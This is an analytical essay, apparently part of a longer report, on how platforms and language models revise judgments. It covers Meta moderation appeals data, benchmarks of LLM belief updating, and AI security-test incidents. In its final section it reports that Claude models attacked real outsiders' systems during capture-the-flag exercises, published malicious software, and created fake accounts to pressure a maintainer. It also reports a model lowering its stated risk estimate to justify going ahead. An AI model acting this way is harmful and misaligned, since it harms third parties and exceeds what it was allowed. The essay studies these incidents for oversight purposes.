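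So users leave about nine in ten post removals unappealed. If every Instagram user with a good case appealed, and Meta judged the appeals correctly, about 4% of the removals were wrong. If the users who did not appeal had equally good cases, the figure would be 37%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, and these data cannot narrow it down much further. Meta warns that some restorations do not correct errors and that some errors never lead to a restoration.

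The Facebook accounts are a special case because Meta classed 98% of the terminations as "account integrity", a category that probably includes many fake accounts whose creators would rather open another account than appeal. It isn't clear why owners of terminated Instagram accounts appeal nearly eight times as often as those on Facebook.

People have other reasons not to appeal. Some don't care about one deleted comment, and some may expect to lose. A few may fear a penalty, since the Act lets platforms suspend people who abuse the complaint system. By Maynard's count, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025.

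Despite these doubts, the number of successful appeals counts in their favour. Meta restored almost 5.5 million accounts in the EU in six months after their owners complained. Unless most of those accounts deserved to stay closed, appeals corrected millions of bad judgments.

Appeals succeeded much more often for some rules than for others. Instagram reversed 59% of the nudity removals that users appealed but only 16% of the hateful conduct removals. One explanation is that software often mistakes harmless pictures for nudity, and a reviewer can easily spot the mistake. Whether a remark is hateful is more a matter of opinion, and a reviewer who is unsure may defer to the first decision.

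### What outside reviewers found

Independent reviewers should be less inclined to defend the platform's first decision. The fullest data on their work comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre, one of the certified bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. It started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions.

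In that year, the Centre overturned 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 decisions it reviewed and upheld the other 1,193. It also issued 7,378 default decisions, ruling for the user because the platform had not supplied the material needed for a review. If those defaults also count as platform errors, the share rises to 88% of all disputes decided.

The larger figure is misleading because nobody looks at the post in a default. A default means only that the platform did not send the file, so its judgment may still have been right. The share of all the Centre's decided disputes in which platforms erred could be anywhere from 17%, if they were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one. Published totals often combine defaults with rulings on the post itself. Tech Policy Press reported that the Centre's early decisions overturned "over three-quarters" of platforms' judgments, though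 it explained that this included cases of missing content. Maynard's figure for all the out-of-court bodies, 85.5% against the platforms, does not separate out defaults.

The 59% also needs breaking down, because most of the reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had left a harmful post up:

| Type of dispute | Cases reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful posts left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
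| Posts removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Accounts suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The last row comes closest to a judgment about a person and has the least evidence. More than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts were eligible, but the Centre could review fewer than 3% of them. For each dispute, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms say they cannot find it, or send something else, such as the user's profile text. The Centre says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the right material. Some cases may involve no such post, since most of the suspensions were for breaking account rules, and a platform can suspend an account for its behaviour.

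Nobody knows how the missing cases would have turned out. The 35% figure is too low if platforms send files mainly when they expect to win. It could be too high if the files they cannot find concern mass suspensions of obviously fake accounts, although people running fake accounts seem unlikely to fill in the Centre's forms. Either way, evidence that exists, or once did, never reaches the reviewer, which is the second of the failures that can keep an old judgment in place.

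Winning an appeal may not help much either. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes that three civil society groups brought over hateful posts, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Platforms can ignore these rulings, much as commanders bypassed the age warnings before the Minab strike.

Very few disputes get that far. Maynard counts about 15,000 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, compared with more than 45 million internal complaints. Many users may not know that the option exists. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and lost accounts with nearly a million followers over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and wrote, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Article 20 requires platforms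 to tell complainants about the out-of-court option. Meta may have done so elsewhere in the message, but someone who read that sentence would reasonably have given up.

Delay can also leave a correction with little or no value, for example when a protest group gets its account back only after the protest. The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta had been slow to fix its wrongful removal of the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections.

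### The Oversight Board's first account ban

The Oversight Board mostly rules on individual posts. Its first decision on permanently disabling an account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), came out on 4 June. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers and asked the Board whether this was right. Two of the account's posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face.

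The Board upheld the ban because of those threats, and it also considered the account's history. The user had received many strikes, the penalty points Meta gives for breaking its rules, and Meta had restricted the account ten times in a year without improvement.

The Board was much less satisfied with the process. The journalist got action only by complaining to Meta employees she knew. Their first request for a review led Meta to remove a post that insulted her, but the two threats stayed up until a second review. A repeat review may therefore consider no more than the original one did. The Board also found Meta's published rules hard to follow and in places contradictory. According to one page, a 30-day restriction can follow five strikes, but another page gives the number as ten. Instagram has almost no penalties between a ban on live broadcasts, which many users never make, and a permanent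 ban.

More than 750 people sent in usable comments. Many had lost accounts for reasons they did not understand, and some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board replied that running a decision through the same automated process again, with the same inputs, is not an effective appeal. It wants users to be able to give written reasons and people to review borderline cases. This is especially important when a single violation can end an account, because one automated error is then enough for a user to lose it.

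The Board offered these as guiding principles and issued no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Meta must respond to formal recommendations within 60 days, but it had no such duty here. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a page from January, Meta promised to implement the decision, but there was little to implement because the ban stood. Meta does not appear to have published a detailed response to the principles since then.

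Meta's practice may be moving the other way. Constantin reports that Meta said in March it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals, and that it later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. A spokesman said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had made the disputed bans reported in the press, including Hanson's.

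A company could make fewer mistakes in its first decisions and still end up with more wrong bans, because its appeals correct fewer of them. Suppose staff wrongly ban 10% of the accounts they examine, and a different person, who is also wrong 10% of the time, hears each appeal. If their errors are independent and everyone appeals, only 1% of the accounts stay wrongly banned. Now suppose an AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes than staff, so it wrongly bans 8.7%. If the same system hears the appeals and sees nothing new, it will probably repeat nearly all of those mistakes, leaving close to 8.7% wrongly banned. The real difference would be smaller, since people's errors are never fully independent.

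A second case on a permanent ban may lead to firmer advice. On 2 December, the Oversight Board announced in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) that it would examine the ban on an account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders. The user never appealed, so without Meta's referral nobody outside the company would have checked the decision. Board member McConnell explains in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board cannot yet accept such cases directly from users.

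### Judging the old post or the present facts

Nearly all these appeals are about whether the platform judged the original post correctly. Correcting a stale classification requires checking whether the judgment still holds. Even an appeals process that makes no mistakes about the original post can leave a stale judgment in place, because the judgment may have been right at the time.

One of the comments that the Oversight Board published with its first case on a permanent ban came from someone who had run an Italian dance chart's Facebook page for more than ten years. Meta suspended the page in December 2025 after a trademark complaint. The writer and the complainant settled, and the complainant withdrew the claim on Meta's own form. The writer says Meta still refused to restore the page and sent generic and automated replies. This is only the writer's account, but if it is accurate, the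 suspension had a basis in December and lost it later. A reviewer who checked only whether there had been a trademark complaint would have found one and kept the page offline.

Hacked accounts raise a similar problem. Constantin writes that Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost several accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Reviewing the material again would not help, since it may well have broken the rules. The reviewer would need to know who controlled the account at the time and who controls it now. Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about hacked accounts.

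Platforms can account for changed circumstances simply by letting penalties expire. Meta's strikes expire after a year, whether or not the user has improved. This resembles lowering confidence in the depot record as it ages, except that a strike counts in full for 12 months and then not at all. Expiry requires no appeal or evidence, so it also works for people who would never complain.

A permanent ban removes most of the evidence that could show it is out of date, because a banned user cannot demonstrate better behaviour on the platform. Several commenters discovered that Meta treats opening a new account as another violation. The Board counted the user's failure to improve in favour of the ban, which seems fair, but the user has no way to show improvement there after the ban. The Board's suggestion of long but temporary suspensions for serious cases with mitigating factors would help, since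 the end of a suspension is a natural time to reassess the user.

Reviewers have good reason to consider only the original post, because anyone can promise to behave. A platform that restored accounts on a promise would soon readmit the journalist's harasser. But reviewers can check whether a trademark claim has been withdrawn or an account recovered, and a sensible rule might reopen a case only for evidence of that kind.

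Article 20 may not require even this. Its phrase about conduct that "does not warrant the measure taken" could cover a user whose conduct has changed, but it more naturally refers to what the user did before the decision. Users also may have only six months to complain after learning of the decision, which is little time for most people to change.

### What happens to strikes and labels

A successful appeal restores the post or account, but the first judgment may remain in other records. If the strike for a wrongly removed post stays on the user's record, they are closer to a ban than they should be. The strike could also affect later decisions, because Meta's reviewers look at an account's strike history when somebody reports the account.

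There is little public evidence on how often appeals correct wrong judgments about people. In one case, Appeals Centre Europe found that a Romanian user's post was not hate speech and advised TikTok to restore it and remove the strike. TikTok said it had done so. Meta's reports count restored posts and accounts but not cancelled strikes. Constantin mentions an influencer whom Meta reinstated, banned again days later over copyright, and then reinstated again. The second ban might have resulted from a leftover label or an unrelated mistake.

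Labels can also spread from one post to many. Meta keeps a list of posts, images and videos that it has found to break its rules, and its software usually removes identical or nearly identical content. If an entry on the list is wrong, each affected user has to appeal separately, and restoring one copy doesn't stop the software from removing the next. Meta says it rechecks an entry when it sees abnormal signals, such as an unusual number of appeals or successful appeals. This is a rare case in which one person's appeal can help somebody else. But it depends on enough people appealing, so a wrong entry could last for years if it affects only a few users and they are too discouraged to appeal.

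Reviewers' decisions also train the software that makes future decisions. A reversal should therefore correct the training data as well as the decision about the post, but Meta does not report how often the training data is corrected.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful study would start with a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. Independent reviewers with the full file would decide which were wrong. The platform would then put the whole sample through its normal appeals process without knowing which cases were part of the study. To test whether the process works, the study would divide the share of wrong bans reversed by the share of right bans reversed, which gives a likelihood ratio. If appeals reversed 60% of the wrong bans and 6% of the right ones, a reversal would be strong evidence of an error. If they reversed 30% of both, a reversal would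 be no evidence of an error, even though the published reversal rate would look reasonable.

The platform could test whether appeals repeat the first decision by hiding that decision from half of the reviewers, human or automated. The experiments in which a language model kept to an answer because the answer was visible suggest that this might matter a good deal. If reviewers who could not see the first decision overturned many more wrong bans, hiding it would be an easy improvement.

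Neither test would detect stale judgments unless the sample included bans that were right when the platform imposed them but had since lost their basis. Platforms could find some of these bans by searching for withdrawn trademark claims and recovered accounts. They could report how many of the banned users had asked for a review, how many got their accounts back, and how many still had the old strike on their record a month later.

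## Do models under-react or over-react to new evidence?

Data on appeals cannot show whether reviewers change their minds too rarely or too often, because nobody knows how many of the disputed decisions were wrong. In a laboratory, researchers can construct the evidence and work out the correct judgment at every step. Such tests can compare two of the views directly, because language models should revise too little if they keep to their first answer and too much if they give way too easily.

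One way to measure the error is to divide the model's revision by the revision that Bayes' rule requires:

reaction ratio = change in the model's log odds ÷ change in log odds that the evidence warrants

On the log odds scale, a piece of evidence warrants the same change whatever the starting point. We can therefore divide the model's change by the warranted change. A ratio of 1 is correct, a lower one means under-reaction, and a higher one means over-reaction. In the depot example, the sighting should divide the starting odds of 2.8 to 1 (74%) by 20. A model that went from 74% to 50% would divide them by only 2.8, which gives a ratio of about 0.34. A model that went from 74% to 1% would have a ratio of about 1.9. Few studies report exactly this ratio, but several measure something close to it.

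### Three errors and a faulty circuit

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, avoid probabilities altogether. In their benchmark, BeliefTrack, a belief state is a set of hypotheses, and each piece of evidence either fits a hypothesis or rules it out. A test proceeds in four steps:

1. The model receives a short list of hypotheses and an explanation of what each one predicts.
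2. Every turn brings new evidence, and sometimes a correction to earlier evidence.
3. After each turn, the model names all the hypotheses that are still possible.
4. A program works out the correct set and compares it with the model's answer. Only an exact match counts.

One task is a version of Wason's number game in which the model receives the numbers instead of choosing them. The other is to find the single fault in an electrical circuit. In one circuit, a battery and a switch feed two parallel branches, one of which contains the resistors R3 and R4 in series.

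| Turn | Evidence | Faults still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current through R4 | Dead battery, switch stuck open, break in R3, break in R4 |
| 2 | No voltage across R4 | Dead battery, switch stuck open, break in R3 |
| 3 | Correction: discard the turn 2 reading. There is no current through R3, and there is voltage across R4 | Break in R4 |

A break in R4 would leave the battery's voltage across the gap, so the reading at turn 2 rules that fault out. The correction withdraws that reading, so a break in R4 is possible again, and the new voltage rules out every other fault. The correct answer is therefore a fault that the model had just ruled out.

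An answer that resembles an earlier one does not prove that the model failed to revise its judgment. Here, the model answered "break in R3", as if it had kept its old list, but its written reasoning suggests that the error came from misreading the table of predictions. It concluded that a break in R4 would show no voltage, then chose R3, although it had already noted that a break there also conflicted with the new reading.

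Xu and colleagues first ran a pilot on 135 cases of the number game with irrelevant remarks added. Qwen3.5-Plus made errors in 46.7% of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31.9% and GPT-5.2 in 20.0%. The pilot figures do not separate the types of error. The main test does, but only for two small models. These are the failure rates for the newer one, Qwen3.5-9B, before any special training:

| Error | Number game | Circuits |
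|---|---|---|
| Losing the right answer when new evidence changes nothing | 47.0% | 43.2% |
| Missing the right answer after a correction | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Letting an irrelevant remark spoil a right answer | 83.7% | 95.4% |

The older model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed at least 97% of the time on every measure. The scoring is harsh because each case ran three times and counted as a failure if any run failed. If the runs were independent, a 60% failure rate would mean that about 26% of single runs failed, and a 95.4% failure rate would mean that about 64% did.

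The same model often changed its answer for no reason and often failed to revise it correctly when it had a reason to. The 60% includes both cases where the model ignored a correction and cases where it ruled out too much after one. In one number game, harmless new evidence led the model to recheck an old result, make a mistake, and reject every hypothesis, including the right one.

In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues asked the model to rank all the hypotheses after each turn. Hypotheses that a correction had made possible again often stayed near the bottom, an under-reaction that contextual inertia predicts. Untrained models also missed corrections more often when the corrections came long after the faulty evidence. A wrong reading is therefore less dangerous if somebody corrects it immediately than if it has stood for many turns, as it may have in an old record.

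The irrelevant remarks were confident assertions, praise for a wrong hypothesis, or pressure to hurry. Assertions such as "I am certain that the correct hypothesis is" followed by a wrong answer hurt performance most in both tasks, and praise usually came second. Xu and colleagues call these assertions appeals to authority, but none of the examples they print mentions an expert or a credential, so confidence alone was apparently enough to have this effect.

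The rules of a puzzle can define such remarks as noise. In other settings, the remarks may carry some information, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that too much filtering could make a model less responsive to legitimate feedback.

### Tests with exact probabilities

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted the old experiments with bags of chips by using a biased coin. The model sees 100 flips, one per turn, and after each flip gives its probability that the next will be heads. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the correct answer is:

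probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After six heads in eight flips, for example, the correct estimate of the chance of heads is 7/10, or 70%. Seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters were tested on this task, and all usually moved in the right direction. But the smaller ones often under-reacted, staying too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently over-reacted, going too far towards 0% or 100%.

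Samanta and colleagues also gave the models the same flips in a single prompt. This visibly changed the smallest models' answers, so part of their error came from seeing the flips over a conversation rather than from the arithmetic. The difference shrank as models got larger, but larger models were still miscalibrated.

Their second task was to infer a user's type from a series of film ratings and predict the user's rating of another film. Llama with 70 billion parameters identified the type better than Llama with 3 billion, but predicted the rating worse. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the correct probabilities and 100 is the worst possible, the larger model scored 45 against 61 for the type and 53 against 28 for the rating. Its better belief about the user did not lead to a better prediction, just as assistants that recognised a broken leg still planned bicycle commutes.

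Llama-3.1-70B both under-reacted and over-reacted to evidence in a study of two-player poker. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had the model estimate an opponent's hidden cards. A program calculated the correct probabilities, once from the cards alone and once also using the opponent's actions. Across 1,084 estimates, the model stayed closer to the calculation that ignored those actions. It gave weak hands a 17% probability, while the program gave them 66%. When the model did revise its estimates, the revisions were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the strength of the evidence was only about 0.06, where 1 would be perfect.

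Ilanyan and Jain describe overly large revisions as belief inertia, a name that seems odd but makes more sense if a model's estimate moves by about the same amount whatever the evidence. Suppose three pieces of evidence warrant changes of 2, 10 and 40 percentage points, and the model moves 15 points each time. It over-reacts to the first two and under-reacts to the third. Its average revision is close to the correct average of about 17 points, so a study that reported only averages would show almost no error.

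Some recent models do far better when they have all the numbers. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt specified how closely reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer in all but one or two of 2,976 cases.

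Two other models from the same companies erred in opposite directions. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to reports that agreed. When a source's three reports were bound to be identical, Haiku counted them as almost three reports instead of one. Treating five reviews of the same database entry as five independent checks would be the same mistake.

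The near-perfect scores show that these models can apply Bayes' rule when a prompt supplies everything they need. In another condition, Shao and colleagues described the dependence between reports in words and withheld the exact figures. Opus 5.5 then matched the original answer in 32% of cases and Sol in 44%. The models no longer had the information to calculate that answer, so these misses were not really errors. But real evidence, such as a photograph of people queueing at a door, also comes without a likelihood ratio, and judging how strong it is is harder than applying the rule.

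### News, experiments and patients

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) tests how models revise their forecasts in response to real news. Its test, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. A model forecasts the event without the news and then with it. The researchers compare the change in its forecast with the change in the combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a site where people estimate the chances of future events.

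The six models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mostly revised their forecasts too little. On average, their forecasts were further from the crowd's after the news than before it. When the researchers classed each change as up, down or none, the best model agreed with the crowd 35% of the time, about the same as guessing among the three. When asked only for the direction instead of a probability, the best model reached almost 49%. The headlines therefore contained useful information that the models could partly recognise but did not turn into suitable probabilities. The two larger reasoning models did worse when given all the news since the question opened instead of one item.

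The crowd is an imperfect standard because its members may have reacted to other news, while the model was given little more than a headline. The models also gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not raise a forecast by 3 percentage points, only leave it unchanged or raise it by about 10. That alone could make models look unresponsive to minor news.

Another study found the opposite error in much stronger models. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a particular line of cancer cells. The models received up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time. No formula gives the correct probability, so the researchers compared the models' revisions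 with whether the hypotheses turned out to be true. If a model's revisions are the right size, hypotheses whose odds it doubles should turn out to be true at twice the odds of similar hypotheses that it left alone.

By this standard, every model over-reacted. The worst, Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, revised its log odds about eight times as far as it should have. At that rate, a model that multiplied the odds by 100 should have multiplied them by less than 2. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between Qwen3 and a specially trained model whose revisions were about right.

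Models also tended to give extra weight to results that came early, and letting Qwen3 reason first weakened this bias. The largest order effect that Igoe and colleagues report for the models they trained changed the odds by about 26%, which is small compared with an eightfold error in log odds.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also found that every model over-reacted on every dataset when choosing successive batches of experiments. It concludes that the models were not entrenched in their earlier beliefs. Its evidence is less direct, however, because it had to infer those beliefs from the experiments the models chose and from another model's reading of their reasoning.

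Models don't always ignore the strength of evidence the way the poker player almost did. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), a model estimated the chance that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Slight, moderate and strong signs of improvement lowered its estimate by an average of 12, 19 and 26 percentage points, and repeated information barely changed it. Signs of deterioration changed the estimate more than signs of improvement did. A careful doctor might act faster on bad news, but that caution should affect the decision about treatment, not the estimated probability. Some of the difference may be harmless, because an estimate that is already low cannot fall very far.

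### Evidence that somebody takes back

Most of these tests only add evidence. People who correct a stale classification often have to withdraw earlier evidence too, and models seem to handle that less well.

*AGM-Bench* tests seven models against the AGM rules for belief revision in 2,400 invented scenarios. The models nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves, but they broke the rule against changing more than necessary. Over a series of revisions, they kept using information that the scenario had retracted and dropped unrelated beliefs. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better, but their performance declined faster over several revisions. Both are now old, so newer reasoning models may not share this weakness.

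Users also withdraw requests in ordinary conversations. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) finds that frontier models sometimes treat a withdrawn request as still active just because the user once made it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a similar fault, in which a model's early guess about what the user meant keeps affecting its answers after the user has explained.

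These faults often disappear when models receive all the information at once. *TurnFlow* (2026) took tasks that models consistently failed over several turns and put all the user's facts and requirements into one prompt, and many of the tasks became solvable. A single tidy prompt is also easier to follow, so the absence of earlier commitments may not explain the whole improvement. But the result fits the snowball problem and the other split instructions that Laban and Hayashi tested.

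*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) reported that, among about 30 early models, those that were good at updating often did worse when no update was necessary. This trade-off does not necessarily mean that developers must choose between models that revise their judgments and models that keep them.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) reports the same trade-off over much longer use. The test covers 10 to 50 conversations with each simulated user, whose opinions on subjects such as health and politics may change, and the model has to estimate those opinions after every conversation. Sometimes the user has seen new evidence, and sometimes there is none, which tests whether the model drifts anyway. When models could look up earlier conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.83 out of 1 for following real changes but 0.61 for resisting drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74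 for following real changes and 0.81 for resisting drift.

The trade-off depends heavily on those two models. Among the six models other than GPT-4o, those that followed real changes better generally also resisted drift better. For example, the larger Llama 3 scored 0.70 and 0.69 on the two measures, and the smaller one scored 0.55 and 0.57. The drift score is also doubtful because it compares only the directions in which the model and the user changed, not how far the model moved.

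Myakala and colleagues avoid this problem with a simpler measure. They calculate how much more often a model substantially changed its estimate when there was new evidence than when there was none. When the models had access to earlier conversations, the difference was 63 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42 for GPT-4o and 19 for the smaller Llama. So a model can become more responsive to evidence without becoming equally responsive to everything else.

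### Why one model can make both errors

The results conflict only if each model has a fixed tendency to revise too much or too little. They fit together better if the error depends on the situation:

| What varies | Favours under-reaction | Favours over-reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The model's earlier answer | Visible, and marked as its own | Hidden, or credited to somebody else |
| How the evidence arrives | As a fact whose relevance the model must work out | As open disagreement or a confident claim |
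| Timing of a correction | Long after the mistake | No clear evidence of over-reaction |
| Strength of the evidence | Strong | Weak |
| Size of the model, in the coin test | Small | Large |

The first row has the best support, because the DeepMind experiment on latitudes changed only whether the answer was visible and who had apparently given it. That experiment, the persuasion study and BeliefTrack's confident remarks all support the second row.

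Conversation can also affect a model's judgment when nobody disputes anything. Samanta and colleagues had models assess real stories of social conflicts. The models rated a simulated user as less at fault when the user told the story in conversation than when the same facts were presented with only neutral acknowledgements in between. This bias shrank in larger models as the facts accumulated, but persisted in many smaller ones.

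A model's size is the least reliable guide to whether it will under-react or over-react. In the forecasting study, the model with 1.5 billion parameters was erratic, and those with 7 and 8 billion were too cautious. In the coin test, the models that overshot were larger still. Models may go from erratic to too cautious and then to overshooting as they grow, but the tasks are too different to tell. Smaller models may also depend more on their initial confidence and on which evidence comes first, although the support for this is weak. Another reason for caution is that two recent models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, err in opposite directions on the same task.

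Models are more likely to under-react in a typical stale classification because they can see their own earlier judgment, and the contrary evidence is implicit and arrives late. When a user argues with a model, the objection is explicit and recent, so over-reaction is more likely. Claims that models under-react and claims that they over-react therefore describe different situations more than different models.

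A general instruction to be more open-minded, or firmer, could easily make matters worse, because it might reduce under-reaction but increase over-reaction, or the reverse.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have given the strongest current models the same evidence, of known strength, in each of these situations. Shao and colleagues tested recent models on problems with exact answers, but put all the evidence in one prompt. Xu and colleagues gave the evidence turn by turn, but separated the types of error for only two small models. Kumaran and colleagues varied whether models could see their first answer, but tested models from 2024 and 2025. Igoe and colleagues tested strong models on realistic evidence, but did not compare visible and hidden answers.

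A better study could start with the six reports from two sources, for which a program can calculate the right probability after each one. It would vary four things separately:

- whether the reports arrive together or one per turn
- whether the model can see its own earlier estimates
- whether a user or a document supplies each report, with the same stated reliability
- whether a correction comes immediately or many turns later

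The researchers would calculate the reaction ratio separately for evidence that supports the model's first answer and evidence that opposes it, because over-reaction to one and under-reaction to the other can cancel in an average. If models favor their own answers, the ratio for opposing evidence should fall when those answers are visible. If they defer to people, the ratio should rise when a user delivers the report, even though the report is no more reliable. A second round could replace the stated reliabilities with realistic evidence, such as photographs or news, to test whether models that calculate correctly can also judge how strong the evidence is.

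Shao and colleagues spent $99.45 testing four commercial models on their 2,976 cases, with four versions of the prompt. Delivering the reports one at a time would cost a few times more, because each case would require several answers, but the cost is not a serious obstacle.

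## Do agents act on evidence that their situation has changed?

The tests so far mostly asked models for an answer. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, reading the results and choosing the next step. An agent that carries on after its situation has changed may not have detected the change, or may have detected it and carried on anyway. Clearer evidence would help only in the first case.

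In 2026, several models attacked real computer systems during security tests. These incidents are unusually useful for telling the two faults apart because investigators could replay the runs from any point with altered evidence, which nobody can do with the Minab strike.

### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which versions of Claude broke into outsiders' systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

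The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model correctly recognised that its practice network was simulated. After about 30 actions it reached the real internet, but it kept treating what it found there as part of the simulation for most of the remaining 1,850 actions. This was a stale classification in the strict sense, even though the world had not changed, because the model had moved somewhere its judgment no longer applied.

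Mythos 5 had plenty of signs that it was on the real internet. When a website's bot protection interfered with its work, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet" and that its plan would be wrong there, but then decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. Later, when security companies' systems installed the malicious software it had published, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

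To test whether the model could recognize such signs, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the other 27%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies had to answer the question and had not spent hours on an exercise whose prompt ruled out internet access. Someone who starts out 99% sure of being in a simulation should explain away the first few odd results. But a dozen independent signs, each only 1.5 times as likely on the real internet, would lower that confidence to 43%, and Mythos 5 encountered far more than a dozen. The signs were not fully independent, since a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of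 them, but the model should have estimated how likely it was that somebody had built such a replica for a single exercise.

Mythos 5's answers also moved in the wrong direction over the run. Anthropic paused it at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero by the time the model published the software, near action 1,400. Contextual inertia would produce this decline, as the model's own remarks about a simulation piled up in its context. At two points, the program running the model replaced its history with a summary, a routine step called compaction. The figure rose to about 40% after the second summary, which fits this explanation, but it fell after the first.

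In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now blames recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified what they were already doing. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak hints of doubts that Mythos 5 did not express, but Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly misleading anyone. It considers the incidents severe cases of known faults, since the models pursued only their assigned tasks and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic has a stake in how people see its models, and METR, an independent evaluator, is also investigating.

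### Doubts that did not change the plan

Anthropic then replayed key moments with altered evidence. The changes had very different effects:

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Signs of a real system | It said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but still went ahead in about 45%, as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never went ahead by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
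| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a business several years old | It still engaged the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | It engaged the target in 23%, nearly always just to read |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It stopped completely |

In the first row, 88% of the replays included a statement that the target might be real and 45% went ahead, so at least 33% did both. This is the assessment's best evidence that believing the target was fake was not the only reason agents went ahead.

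"Might be real" is weaker than "is real", of course. But a small chance should be enough to stop an attack on strangers, because going ahead makes sense only if:

benefit of the attack > chance that the target is real × harm if it is

In one exchange, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In 56% of such exchanges, the model withdrew its admission and insisted there was no risk. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. The researchers' question contained no new evidence about the target, so the model was adjusting its belief to suit its plan.

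Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, whose website the model found and attacked. In 89% of its answers the model recognised that the company was real, but it assumed that the organisers had arranged access. Its behaviour therefore changed a lot in response to evidence about permission, but not to more evidence that the company was real. When the researchers asked who had given permission, the model always conceded that it had none. It could have worked this out unprompted, but it raised the question in only 1.5% of replays. It is hard to call this either a wrong belief or disregard of a right one, because the model had hardly considered whether it had permission.

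### The same question with a different answer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident in July. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. This time, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations.

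Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", which suggested that it took them for part of the test. In August, AISI was still unsure how far the model had believed this, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full technical report, tried to find out:

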